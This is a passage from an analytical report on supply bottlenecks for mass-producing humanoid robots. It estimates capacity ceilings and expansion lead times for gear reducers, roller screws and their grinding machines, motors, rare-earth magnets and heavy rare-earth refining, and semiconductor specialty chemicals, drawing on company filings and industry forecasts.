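| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | high |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | lower than for roller screws |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | not ranked |
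| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | medium |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | low |
| Standard bearings | far above the others | low |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply. Industrial robot makers will keep buying reducers, and if existing customers kept 80% of the supply, the limit would fall from 500,000 humanoids to 100,000. Makers of other robots, such as quadrupeds, compete for the same parts. The figures imply four planetary reducers in each quadruped, so the 81,000 quadrupeds built in 2025 would have used about 11% of world output, compared with 3% for humanoids.

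McKinsey considers roller screws an even more acute risk than strain wave reducers, while Denain and Rivière find a ceiling three times as high for roller screws as for planetary and cycloidal reducers. Their ceilings reflect how much the industry makes now, whereas McKinsey also considers how few suppliers there are and how hard it is for them to add output that buyers will accept. Planetary reducers could run short first but recover quickly, because many gear makers could produce them, while roller screws could run short later and then hold production back for years. McKinsey's ranking is a judgement without published capacities or build times, so it can't show how long any shortage would last.

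The two studies agree on standard bearings. The world makes tens of billions of bearings a year, so a million humanoids with 100 bearings each would need at most 1% of them. But that total includes every type, and a line that makes bearings for washing machines can't easily switch to crossed-roller bearings. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of precision bearing capacity at 40%, Japan's at 25% and Germany's at 20%. It gives no volumes, so it is unclear how many humanoids this capacity could supply.

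### Strain wave reducers may be scarcer than they look

The estimate that the supply of strain wave reducers would limit production to a million humanoids assumes world output of about 12 million reducers a year, which looks too high. Leaderdrive, which describes itself as the world's second-largest maker after Harmonic Drive Systems, had capacity for 640,000 a year at the end of 2025. Harmonic Drive Systems planned to reach 2.64 million a year at its plants in Japan by 2022. Together that is about 3.3 million, so smaller makers would have to produce almost 9 million to reach 12 million.

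Market data point the same way. The industry overview in Laifual's listing document, written by a consultancy that Laifual paid, puts shipments for robots in China at 1.4 million units in 2025. China accounted for 1.3 billion yuan of the 3.3 billion yuan world market. If prices were the same everywhere, the world total for robots would be about 3.5 million units. The true figure is probably lower because Chinese makers generally charge less, although uses outside robotics would add to it.

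At 12 per robot, 3.5 million strain wave reducers would be enough for at most about 290,000 humanoids, which would make the reducers the scarcest part in the table.

The number used in each robot is also uncertain. The same industry overview gives a figure of about 20 per humanoid, but it also reports that humanoids took 11% of China's 1.4 million units and that Chinese makers shipped 15,200 humanoids. Those figures imply only about 10 per robot, perhaps because many of the robots were simpler models.

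Dexterous hands could sharply increase the number of geared joints per robot. According to humanoidalpha's *Harmonic Drive Systems*, a presentation by Harmonic Drive Systems lists about 12 geared joints in two arms, at least 8 in the legs and about 15 in one five-fingered hand. Two such hands would raise the total from about 20 to about 50. If every joint used a strain wave reducer, 3.5 million reducers would supply about 175,000 robots without these hands but only about 70,000 with them.

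Finger joints need much smaller reducers than knees or shoulders, and Denain and Rivière warn that existing suppliers may not have the right capacity to make them. But they note that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full hand dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. The demand for tiny reducers therefore depends partly on how good the software becomes.

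### How long recent expansions took

Several reducer makers have published dates for their expansions. The Japanese dates come from Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) and *New plant for production of precision gears* by Nabtesco, the largest maker of cycloidal reducers. The date of Nabtesco's announcement comes from SEISANZAI Japan's *Nabtesco to build new reducer plant* (2022). The Chinese dates come from Leaderdrive's reply to the stock exchange, Laifual's listing document and its interim results (2026).

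| Maker and project | Added capacity | Start | Planned full output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems, Japan: new lines in an existing building | from 150,000 to 220,000 a month | announced October 2021 | August 2022 | 10 months |
| Nabtesco, Japan: new plant | from 1 to 2 million a year | announced February 2022 | 2026 | about 4 years |
| Laifual, China: more capacity before its new plant opens | from 39,600 to 80,000 a month | end of 2025 | end of 2026 | 12 months |
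| Laifual, China: new plant | 800,000 a year | stock market listing, June 2026 | opens by end of 2027, full output probably 2028 | 18 months to opening |
| Leaderdrive, China: new plant | not stated | share sale, December 2024 | 2029 | 4 to 5 years |

Most of these dates are planned, but Laifual had already reached 64,800 a month by July 2026, a rise of 64% in about seven months.

Expansion was much faster where a building already existed. Harmonic Drive Systems, expecting demand to grow, finished its Ariake building in September 2019, so when it expanded in 2022 it needed only six months to buy and install equipment. The ten months in the table exclude the building's construction. Putting up a building early costs relatively little and can shorten a supplier's later response by a year or more.

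Laifual's estimates for its new greenfield plant add up to 14 to 16 months. The company says construction usually takes about a year, machines should be in place about a month after that, and training takes one to three months. Full output will take longer, because Laifual had not chosen its land when it wrote the document and plans to keep buying equipment through 2028. The plan includes the ten bearing lines, which suggests that a reducer maker can add capacity to make some of its own precision bearings on the same schedule.

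Nabtesco allowed about 19 months from announcement to a finished building, then more than two years to install machines and raise output. Weak demand may have left the company no reason to hurry. Quartr's *Nabtesco (6268) Q2 2024 earnings summary* reports a slump in robot demand just as costs for the new plant appeared in the accounts. By March 2026 the order backlog for Nabtesco's reducer business was 29% higher than a year before, according to Envalith.

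Construction speed explains even less of Leaderdrive's schedule. In 2024 it finished adding capacity for 500,000 reducers a year, at a time when it was using only 43% of its capacity. It then held back spending on its next plant, and by the end of May 2026 it had spent only 6% of the money from its share sale on the project. In July 2026 it moved the completion date from December 2026 to December 2028. It expects to reach 40% of planned output in 2027, 70% in 2028 and 100% in 2029. Leaderdrive could probably have built much faster if it had needed the output.

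Its caution made sense at the time. In 2025 Leaderdrive made 434,000 reducers, 72% more than the year before, and still used only 68% of its capacity. It could have made another 206,000, enough for about 17,000 humanoids at 12 reducers each, which is slightly more than the world built that year. However, Leaderdrive's capacity figures are theoretical and don't account for ramp-up or the time lost when a line switches products.

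Harmonic Drive Systems also has reason to be careful. It had hoped for 10 billion yen of humanoid sales in the year to March 2027. In November 2025 it expected 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders in the year to March 2026 and said orders might double or triple the following year, according to Investing.com's *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). Even if orders tripled, they would reach only 7.5 billion yen.

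By August 2026 Laifual had little spare capacity left. It was using up to 95% of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, equal to six months of output at July's capacity. According to its listing document, leading suppliers deliver within three to four weeks. That now looks closer to the time needed to make a reducer than to the wait for a large new order. The wait would not necessarily be six months, because some of the existing orders may be for later delivery.

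### The wait for grinding machines

A plant that makes roller screws needs thread grinders. Leaderdrive says that only a few German and Japanese companies make accurate enough ones, and that imported grinders take 12 to 24 months to arrive. If a screw maker orders its grinders on the day it decides to expand, and then needs about six months to set them up, pass customers' tests and raise output, its capacity lead time is 18 to 30 months. Fast construction in China can't shorten that, because the building would be ready before the machines.

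Chinese thread grinders may relieve the shortage. Leaderdrive buys its grinders from Jiangsu Juanji, a company controlled by Leaderdrive's main shareholders. The grinders cost 1.5 to 2 million yuan each, far less than the €600,000 to €1 million that Leaderdrive lists for a German machine. According to Leaderdrive, they can grind the long nuts used in humanoids faster than imported machines, and 80% of the parts meet its standard. Leaderdrive gave these figures while defending its purchases from a related company, so they need confirmation from an independent buyer.

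The machine tool maker Jiangsu Juanji was founded in 2020, began trial production in 2023 and made its main progress on thread grinders in 2025. It took about five years to develop a suitable machine, and production is still small. Leaderdrive bought 19 machine tools from it in 2025, including some that were not grinders. Most of Jiangsu Juanji's thread grinder capacity serves Leaderdrive, so other screw makers can't yet count on it. Jiangsu Juanji also buys precision screws, guide rails and measuring scales for its machines from foreign suppliers, so a severe shortage of those parts could slow production of the grinders that screw makers need.

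Making a million humanoids a year might require about 3,300 thread grinders. This rough estimate assumes that each robot has ten roller screws, each screw needs two hours of thread grinding in total, and each grinder runs 6,000 hours a year. At Jiangsu Juanji's prices, the grinders would cost at most 6.6 billion yuan, or a little under $1 billion. That is a modest sum for an industry of that size, but 3,300 grinders is well over a hundred times the number of machine tools that Leaderdrive bought in 2025.

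Other companies may add to the supply of thread grinders. The German company Junker Group offers machines that grind a nut's internal thread straight from a blank, without a separate cutting step. The Chinese company Huachen sells a thread grinder for 3.2 million yuan. Screw makers can also cut threads with a ring of hard cutters, or press them into the steel with rollers, which is much faster than grinding but usually less accurate.

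Robot makers can also redesign their products. Ball screws are easier to buy than roller screws, and a robot with only rotating joints needs no roller screws, although it needs more reducers. In September 2026 Harmonic Drive Systems agreed with another Japanese company, NPR-Riken, to develop a resin strain wave reducer, according to a company notice listed by Daiwa Investor Relations. Resin parts can be moulded in seconds, but they are weaker than steel ones and would probably suit a robot's fingers better than its knees.

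Established producers still dominate roller screws. KGG's *The application of planetary roller screws in humanoid robots and market development* (2025) says China imports about 80% of its supply and that a few leading makers, including GSA, Rollvis and Ewellix, hold more than 70% of the market. KGG sells competing screws, so it has an interest in describing a gap that Chinese firms could fill. It reports that some Chinese companies already mass-produce the screws and that many more are still testing theirs. The German bearing maker Schaeffler entered the market by buying Ewellix in 2022. Such a purchase can quickly give a company the machines and staff, but it doesn't increase world output.

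### How long it takes to train the people

Grinding and gear-cutting machines need setters, skilled workers who mount the tools, adjust the machine and correct it as the tools wear. Laifual expects to train production staff in one to three months, but it wants to hire about 200 people with relevant experience. A single plant can recruit them from competitors, but if every maker expanded at once, many of the new workers would have to learn the job from the beginning.

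The Japanese company Nidec-Shimpo opened a reducer plant in the Philippines in January 2019. Rappler reports that it had sent 100 workers to Japan for training beforehand, that 70 had finished the course, and that another 46 followed. The plant was to start at 10,000 to 25,000 reducers a month and reach 100,000 by the end of the year, according to *Japanese firm launches new line of robotic parts* (Cahiles-Magkilat, 2019). This suggests that a company with experienced plants elsewhere can train workers for a new plant while building it, but the plan doesn't show whether the plant met its target.

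Automation reduces the need for setters. Harmonic Drive Systems put more automation into its 2022 lines, and Leaderdrive says its Chinese grinders correct automatically for heat, vibration and tool wear. Laifual says leading makers have cut some key steps from hours to minutes. Such improvements can raise output from existing machines before new ones arrive.

### Could reducer output rise fourfold by 2030, or thirtyfold?

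Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. That is growth of 26% a year from 2025 to 2028, and 32% a year from 2025 to 2030. Chinese makers of strain wave reducers are growing faster. Leaderdrive's output more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. If Laifual reaches its target for the end of 2026 and then adds its new plant, its capacity will be about 3.7 times what it was at the end of 2025.

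The forecast is less certain for cycloidal reducers. Nabtesco planned to double its capacity in four years, which is only 19% a year. Its target of 2 million reducers a year equals Denain and Rivière's estimate of present world output, so either that estimate is too low or Nabtesco has a lot of unused capacity. Either would leave more room for robots than the ceiling suggests. A fourfold rise by 2030 therefore seems reasonable for reducers as a whole, provided that orders keep growing. Leaderdrive's two-year delay shows how quickly a maker will slow down if orders stop growing.

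Demand could grow faster still. If humanoid output reached 50,000 in 2026, in line with Counterpoint's forecast, and then tripled each year, it would be 450,000 in 2028 and 1.35 million in 2029. At 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers each, the 2029 robots would need 8.1 million planetary and 5.4 million cycloidal reducers, 2.7 times present output of each. Makers on course to quadruple output by 2030 could supply that many only if other buyers gave up almost all of their share.

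Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that reducer output could grow by a factor of 10 to 30 in response to a sudden jump in demand. They point out that making reducers requires no clean rooms, that tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres, and that Chinese makers invest heavily and accept low profits. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* supports the last point, describing a price war in which Laifual kept expanding while it lost money.

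A tenfold rise over three years means multiplying output by about 2.2 each year, and a thirtyfold rise means multiplying it by about 3.1. Laifual plans to double its capacity in 2026. The whole industry would have to grow slightly faster than that for three years in a row to achieve even a tenfold rise.

If present output of strain wave reducers is 3.5 million a year, a tenfold rise would take about 39 more plants of the size that Laifual is planning. Together they would need around 1,100 production lines for the cups, 1,100 for the rings and 1,600 for the plugs, as well as almost 8,000 experienced workers. Laifual has set aside 55% of about HK$1.1 billion for its expansion, so 39 such projects would cost roughly $3 billion, much less than one leading-edge fab. A thirtyfold rise would take about 127 plants and $10 billion.

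Robot makers or governments could find that money if demand were strong enough. The machines would be harder to get, because their makers would need to expand before most of the reducer plants could open. Car-gear makers own many similar machines and could convert some of them to make planetary reducers. Strain wave reducers have finer teeth and thinner walls, so making them would depend more on new equipment. A tenfold rise within three years looks possible if machine makers start expanding at the same time as reducer makers, but a thirtyfold rise would require machine makers to have started well before then.

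## How long does it take to add motors and the magnets inside them?

A new line for winding and assembling motors probably takes one to two years to reach full output. The magnets take longer. Outside China, a new magnet plant takes about three years from groundbreaking to first commercial deliveries, and adding capacity to refine the scarcest magnet ingredients takes more than two years even at an existing refinery. China makes over 90% of the world's strongest magnets and can expand faster, so a robot maker's wait depends heavily on whether it can buy Chinese magnets.

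### Motors are the easy part

A joint motor has a fixed ring, the stator, and a rotor that turns inside it. A press punches thin toothed rings from sheet steel, and a machine stacks and bonds them to form the stator. These insulated layers, called laminations, waste less energy than solid steel because they block stray currents that the changing magnetic field would otherwise create. A winding machine then wraps copper wire around the teeth. The maker glues magnets to the rotor, spins it to check its balance, and adds or removes a little material to correct any imbalance. Finally, the maker attaches a position sensor so that the controller can switch the current between coils at the right moment.

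Winding motors is quick. A machine that wound one stator a minute for 6,000 hours a year would finish 360,000, enough for nearly 13,000 robots with 28 motors each. Making a million robots a year would take about 80 of these machines, or about 220 if each robot also had 50 small motors in its hands, as Tesla's newest design does. By comparison, the roller screws for a million robots might require about 3,300 thread grinders.

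McKinsey expects few problems with motor supply because electric vehicles and factory equipment already use similar motors in large numbers, although robot makers still have to adapt and certify them. The overlap with electric vehicles is only partial, because many car motors use thick rectangular copper bars, whereas small joint motors usually use round wire, as drone and power-tool motors do. But many of the same suppliers provide the steel, wire, magnets and test equipment for both. Some car-parts companies are already moving into robot motors, including Bosch, whose partnership with the German robot maker Neura covers motor production.

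Recent plants for car motors took two to three years. Nidec announced a plant in Novi Sad, Serbia, in 2021 and opened it in 2023. BMW announced in 2022 that it would build electric drives at its engine plant in Steyr, Austria, and started series production in 2025. BMW timed that start to the launch of a new car, so a company in a hurry could probably start sooner. In China, where construction is faster, one to two years seems realistic for a new site, and a maker with spare floor space could add a line sooner than that.

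Position sensors may run short before motors, since Denain and Rivière's ceiling for high-resolution sensors is just over a quarter of their ceiling for servo motors. McKinsey estimates that 40% of position-sensor capacity is in China, 30% in Japan and 15% in Germany.

### How many magnets a million robots would need

An electric car's drive motor contains 2 to 4 kg of rare-earth magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare Earth Elements*. If each humanoid robot needs 3 kg of magnets in total, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes.

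Judging from the IEA's figures, the world used about 90,000 tonnes of the four main magnet rare earths in 2024. These elements make up roughly 30% of a magnet's weight, so world magnet output is probably somewhat under 300,000 tonnes a year. The magnets for a million humanoids would take a little over 1% of that output.

Capacity outside China is far smaller. *Non-China Sintered NdFeB Capacity Map*, an analysis by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, puts it at 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year, and actual output is well below that because some plants are still improving their yields or waiting for carmakers' approval. The same million humanoids would need at least a fifth of that capacity. Chinese companies build more than 90% of humanoids today and can buy magnets at home, so a shortage outside China would mainly affect their American and European competitors.

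### From the finished magnet back to the ore

A magnet plant depends on several earlier stages, each with its own equipment. Starting from the finished magnet, they are:

- Magnet making. The plant mills an alloy to a fine powder and presses it in a magnetic field, which lines up the grains. It then sinters the blocks, heating them until the grains fuse without fully melting. After that it cuts, coats and magnetises them.
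- Alloying. A furnace melts rare-earth metal with iron and boron, and a strip caster pours the melt onto a cold spinning wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes.
- Metal making. An electric current passes through a bath of molten salt and turns rare-earth oxides into metal.
- Separation. A refinery splits a mixture of rare earths into individual oxides.

Separation is slow because the elements are chemically so alike. Most refineries use solvent extraction, in which a watery solution and an oily solvent mix and settle apart in a long row of tanks. Each stage moves slightly more of one element than of its neighbour into the solvent. If a stage multiplies the ratio between two elements by *β*, then *n* stages multiply it by *β*^*n*. With *β* = 1.5, going from an equal mixture to 99.9% purity takes about 17 stages:

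*n* = ln 1,000 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17

Real refineries need many more tanks, because their operators want to recover both elements and the ore contains a dozen others. A change in one tank also spreads slowly through the rest, so operators may wait weeks to see its full effect. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, had this problem at its refinery in Sillamäe, Estonia. Its *Neo Successfully Commissions Heavy Rare Earth Separation Production Line in Europe* (2026) reports that a small new line was running at its planned rate in April 2026, but staff were still working to keep the product's purity stable.

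Equipment for these stages can take several years to obtain outside China, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The scarce items include separation tanks, strip casters, electrolysis cells for making metal, and the presses that align the powder. New producers also lack know-how, such as data on how elements divide between the two liquids at each separation stage, so a Western company with the money and the building may still lack a working process.

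### How long recent projects took

The table gives dates for four projects outside China. All the dates for the second Texas plant and for the production stages at Fort Worth come from MP Materials (2026), an American company that mines rare earths and makes magnets.

| Project | Start | First output | Commercial or full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo, Narva, Estonia: magnets, 2,000 tonnes a year | groundbreaking, July 2023 | May 2025 | first commercial deliveries, September 2026 |
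| MP Materials, Fort Worth, Texas: metal, alloy and magnets, about 1,000 tonnes a year at first | announced December 2021 | metal, 2024 | alloy and finished magnets, 2025 |
| MP Materials, Northlake, Texas: magnets, about 7,000 tonnes a year | government partnership, July 2025 | commissioning starts in 2028 (planned) | later than 2028 |
| Lynas, Gebeng, Malaysia: heavy rare-earth separation | announced October 2025 | samarium, March 2026 | first full set of products, late 2027 or 2028 (planned) |

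The Narva plant has the clearest record. Evertiq's *Neo Magnequench starts construction of Europe's first rare earth magnet manufacturing facility* reported the groundbreaking, and the plant was operating 22 months later. Neo Performance Materials puts construction at 500 days, which must leave out part of those 22 months. By September 2025 the plant was shipping samples for carmakers' suppliers to test. Commercial deliveries began a year later, according to Neo Performance Materials, so qualification and early ramp-up together took 16 months.

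The first deliveries were for a single motor customer, and Neo expected two or three programmes to be in production by the end of 2026. If the plant needs another year to reach 2,000 tonnes, it will have taken more than four years from groundbreaking, plus the planning before that. Car programmes usually keep the same magnet supplier for the life of a model, and Neo has reserved some capacity for Bosch, so robot makers that want European magnets may have to wait for the next expansion.

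Neo plans to raise capacity at Narva to 5,000 tonnes and was still designing that phase in September 2026. Public funding adds delay. According to ERR News' *EU to fund permanent magnet production line in Estonia*, the European Union opened a call for funding in December 2025 and selected a Neo project for 3,000 tonnes of magnets in October 2026, but it won't publish final grant terms until early 2027. A company can use that wait of more than a year to do engineering work and order machines.

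MP Materials opened its Fort Worth plant in stages, making metal first and magnets last. Finished magnets came three to four years after the announcement. SMM dates the plant's start to 2024, which matches the first metal, so a robot maker relying on that date would have expected magnets a year too early.

MP Materials has strong government support for its Northlake plant, including a ten-year purchase commitment from the Pentagon and about $200 million in state and local incentives. It also began ordering equipment before it broke ground. Even so, commissioning will start at least two and a half years after the Pentagon deal. If buyers then need 16 months to qualify the magnets, as they did at Narva, large commercial deliveries will begin in 2029 or 2030.

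### Heavy rare earths are the hardest to add

Ordinary rare-earth magnets weaken as they heat up, and a strong opposing field from the motor's coils can then demagnetise them permanently. Adding small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which are heavy rare earths, prevents this. Most of the rare-earth content is neodymium and praseodymium, which are light rare earths.

Few places produce the heavy elements. The most important deposits are clays in southern China and Myanmar, which together mined about 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, according to the IEA. Myanmar alone supplied over 40%, much of it from informal mines in Kachin State, and local conflict closed the border with China at the end of that year. Hard-rock mines elsewhere yield mostly light elements. A higher dysprosium price does little to raise their output, because they would also have to sell the large amounts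 of cheap cerium and lanthanum that come with each extra tonne of dysprosium. New clay mines could help, but they would need permits and time to build.

The Australian company Lynas is the main commercial source of separated heavy rare earths outside China. Its Malaysian refinery has operated since 2012. It made its first dysprosium in May 2025 and its first terbium a month later, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s rare-earth crown* (2026). Lynas announced a larger heavy rare-earth plant at the site in October 2025 and produced samarium five months later, slightly ahead of schedule, according to NS Energy's *Lynas announces first Samarium oxide output in Malaysia*.

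That quick result covered only one product and came from a company with an operating refinery and an experienced team. In April 2026 Lynas expected to have the full range by late 2027. By July the project was over budget (Gao, 2026, *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*). By November the planned date for yttrium, one of the first set of products, was 2028. Adding heavy separation to a working refinery therefore takes two to three years. A new refinery would also need a site, permission to handle the thorium and uranium in many ores, and experienced staff.

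Neo is being more cautious. It built its small line at Sillamäe partly as a test bed, so that operators could practise before it builds a larger plant, according to Neo Performance Materials' *Neo's European Separation Facility Named a Strategic Project*. The small line adds a step to the schedule but should reduce the risk of a long, expensive ramp-up.

Magnet makers can also use less of the heavy elements through grain boundary diffusion, in which they coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it. The element seeps in along the edges of the grains, where it is most effective. But only one company outside China sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price and with a longer wait, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

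### Expansion in China

JL Mag, one of China's largest magnet makers, raised its capacity from about 23,000 tonnes a year at the end of 2022 to 38,000 at the end of 2024. In those two years it added as much capacity as all the plants outside China have combined. In January 2025 it announced another 20,000 tonnes, which it planned to build in two years.

Two years is about as long as the 22 months Neo needed to start production at Narva, but JL Mag's project is ten times the size. Chinese makers also have experienced staff, nearby suppliers of furnaces and presses, and customers who have already approved their products, so they probably lose less time after opening. Outside China, refining projects cost 20% to over 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to run, according to the IEA.

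China took almost two decades to raise its share of sintered magnets from about half in 2005 to 94% in 2024, while Japan's share fell from nearly half to around 5%. World demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, and the IEA describes the market as well supplied for most of that time. Chinese producers therefore managed one doubling in about nine years without much strain, but a robot boom could eventually require a much faster one.

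The market researcher IDTechEx warns of a worldwide glut of rare earth magnets over the coming decade, with demand growing by half while American output rises more than twentyfold, according to IT-Online's *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* (2026). The IEA expects existing plants outside China, even after planned expansions, to meet less than 20% of demand outside China in 2035. Both forecasts could be right, since IDTechEx counts Chinese capacity and the IEA leaves it out. If trade stays open, cheap Chinese magnets could undercut a new Western plant, which is why price guarantees matter to these projects.

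### What the export controls showed

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers stopped production lines. This was a loss of supply rather than a surge in demand, but it tested how fast buyers could find another source.

Most buyers could not switch to magnet suppliers outside China. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, about four times the capacity of plants elsewhere. Trade recovered within months because Chinese officials granted export licences. Licensing was slow at first, and every shipment needed its own licence. European companies filed more than 2,000 applications, and officials had approved just over half by December 2025, according to Investing News Network's *China Eases Rare Earth Export Rules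 for Magnet Makers After Trump-Xi Summit*. That month China introduced year-long licences for individual customers, but only large Chinese producers could apply, according to TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences*.

Changing the product was faster than building a plant. Within about six months, many magnet makers had begun replacing the restricted elements with holmium, but China added holmium to its list of restricted elements in October 2025. Others ground the powder more finely to make magnets that work at up to about 150 °C without heavy rare earths. Some Chinese companies put magnets into finished motors before export, because motors did not need an export licence. A robot maker could likewise import complete actuators, but it would then depend on China for more of the robot.

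Shortages of some materials have lasted. Yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat, is a useful comparison even though these magnets don't need it. Japan received 4,000 kg of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, down from 51,000 kg a year earlier, and the European price was about 125 times the Chinese price, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. Little new supply has appeared after more than a year of extreme scarcity. Dysprosium and terbium prices in Europe were about five times Chinese levels in 2026.

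Refining is slowly shifting away from the leading country, whose share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to Enlit, mainly because of projects that began before the controls.

New plants could also lose access to Chinese machinery. In October 2025 China announced controls on equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths, and on foreign products made with Chinese materials. It soon suspended them, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. If the controls take effect, Western magnet projects will have to rely on the few equipment makers elsewhere, which could add years to their schedules.

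### Motors with weaker magnets or none

Robot joints may not need heavy rare earths as much as cars do. Grease, sensors and contact with people all limit how hot a joint can safely run, so magnets rated to 150 °C should be enough for many joints. They may not be enough for a leg motor that holds a heavy load without moving, since it draws a large current and gets little cooling.

Replacing rare-earth magnets altogether costs more in weight. The torque *T* of a motor is roughly proportional to the magnetic field *B* between rotor and stator, the current *A* around each unit of the stator's circumference, and the rotor's volume *V*:

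*T* ∝ *B* × *A* × *V*

Ferrite magnets, the cheap ceramic type on refrigerator doors, produce about a third of the field of neodymium magnets, so a rotor needs about three times the volume to give the same torque at the same current. If a robot has 28 motors that average 300 grams and each triples in weight, the robot gains about 17 kg, and its legs need stronger motors to carry the extra load. Designers can recover part of the loss by arranging the magnets so that their fields combine. They can also run a weaker motor faster through a higher gear ratio, but the joint then moves more slowly or becomes harder to push back by hand, which matters for safety.

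Some car motors contain no permanent magnets. BMW's motors from Steyr instead use copper coils on the rotor, which receive current through sliding contacts. The coils heat the rotor and the contacts take up space, and both problems are easier to handle in a car than in a robot's elbow.

Large-scale substitution takes years. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government worked with industry to use less of them, and the country's demand eventually fell to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. Robot makers could start where weight matters least, for example by putting ferrite motors in the wheels of warehouse robots and keeping neodymium magnets for arms and legs.

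## How long does it take to add specialty chemicals and materials?

New capacity for a specialty chemical or material usually takes two to four and a half years from the decision to build (or the nearest published date) to the first commercial supply. Expanding an existing plant can be quicker, and one recent American project took 16 months. Construction may take only half of the time, because customers test the output at length before relying on it. Robot makers rarely buy these materials themselves, but their suppliers of chips, batteries and gears do.

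### What makes a material "specialty"

Dozens of plants can supply ordinary sulphuric acid, and buyers care mostly about its price. Chipmakers clean wafers with the same acid, but in grades that may contain only about ten parts per trillion of any one metal, or ten grams in a million tonnes. Few companies can make, store and ship acid that pure. Other specialty materials are hard to copy because their makers keep the recipes secret. Specialty materials also usually sell in small volumes, so the market supports only a few makers.

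Photoresist has all of these features. It is a liquid that chipmakers spread over a wafer. Light changes how easily it dissolves, and the part that stays on the wafer protects the silicon beneath it during etching. Japanese companies hold about 90% of the world market, according to Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* (2024).

A robot industry would need very little of it. The main processors for a million humanoids take about 11,000 wafers. Suppose each wafer gets 60 coats of photoresist and each coat uses 2 millilitres:

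11,000 × 60 × 0.002 litres ≈ 1,300 litres

That is a little over a tonne. Even at $5,000 a litre it would cost less than $7 million, while the parts for a million robots cost at least $30 billion, over 4,000 times as much. A chipmaker can't skip a coat or switch to another resist without new tests, so a shortage of one tonne could delay all of those robots.

The supplier, however, earns only the price of each tonne it sells, and expanding can be expensive. Fuso Chemical, which makes ultra-pure silica particles for polishing wafers, is spending ¥40 billion (about $250 million) to raise its capacity by roughly 20%, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment* (2026).

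### From process design to pure output

Engineers first have to make a laboratory recipe work in large vessels. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the wall area to carry away heat. A reaction that is safe in a flask can therefore overheat in a plant unless engineers redesign the cooling or add the ingredients more slowly.

Many of the ingredients are flammable, toxic or corrosive, so authorities want to see plans for fires, leaks and waste before approving construction. Design and permits can take most of a year, even on a site the company already owns. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), the largest photoresist maker, decided in August 2023 to add a building at its plant in Koriyama, Japan. According to TOK's *Notice regarding Construction of New Manufacturing Building in Koriyama Plant*, construction was to start 11 months later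 and production in the second half of 2026.

The firm also has to order reaction vessels, distillation columns, filters and pipes. Bare steel would shed metal into the product, so makers of very pure chemicals line much of this equipment with glass or fluorine-based plastics. These linings are specialty materials too, with their own suppliers and waiting times.

During commissioning, staff check the plant for leaks, then run it with the real ingredients. Reaching the required purity takes longer. If each distillation removes 90% of a metal, five in a row reduce it from one part per million to ten parts per trillion. But new pipes, seals and filters also release impurities, so staff flush the line repeatedly and may have to discard the first batches.

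### Testing by customers can take as long as construction

Harima Chemicals makes the resins that go into photoresist, and its new plant in Kakogawa, Japan, will roughly double its capacity with only 750 square metres of floor space. According to Harima's *Start of Construction of New Resist Resin Plant and New Research Building* (2026), construction was due to run from June 2026 to June 2027, with pilot production starting in July 2027 and mass production in June 2028. The pilot stage therefore takes 11 months, almost as long as construction. Harima doesn't say how that time will be spent. Some will go on stabilising the process, but resist makers and the chipmakers they supply also need samples from the new plant for their own tests.

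TOK expects a similar wait on the chipmaker's side. Its managers told investors in February 2026 that the choice of resists for the newest chip process was nearly final, and that evaluating them in that process would take about a year (*2025年12月期決算説明会 Q＆A要旨*, 2026). Each new generation of chips needs hundreds of test cycles between the resist supplier and the chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware.

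A new plant for an existing product can also need new approval. Chipmakers generally require suppliers to tell them before changing sites, equipment or ingredients, because a tiny difference in impurities can ruin chips. Some suppliers try to shorten the exchange by building near their customers. In August 2024, JSR (2024), another Japanese resist maker, announced a plant in South Korea where it will carry out the last production steps for a new type of resist and check its quality. It expected to open the plant in 2026.

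### Published timelines

No data set for these materials seems to match VerWey's record of 635 fabs. The nearest substitute is the one-page summaries published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, which subsidises some projects and gives the date when supply should begin. They include plans by Toyo Gosei for photoresist ingredients, Chemours-Mitsui for a resin used in chipmaking machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical for quartz powder, used to make the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. The scheme is small, with only 23 approved semiconductor plans in a Japanese Cabinet Office list.

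The other dates in the table come from the companies. These companies include Arkema (2026), which makes PVDF, a plastic that binds the powders in battery electrodes, and Tri Chemical Laboratories, which makes chemicals for etching and coating wafers.

| Material and maker | Added capacity | Count starts | Supply begins | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVDF, Arkema, US | – | announced February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
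| Glass cloth for chip substrates, Nittobo, Japan | about 200% | subsidy approved August 2025 | July 2027 (planned) | 23 months |
| Resist resin, Harima, Japan | about 100% | construction, June 2026 | June 2028 (planned) | 24 months |
| Etching and coating chemicals, Tri Chemical, Japan | – | study announced December 2022 | first half of 2025 (planned) | about 2.5 years |
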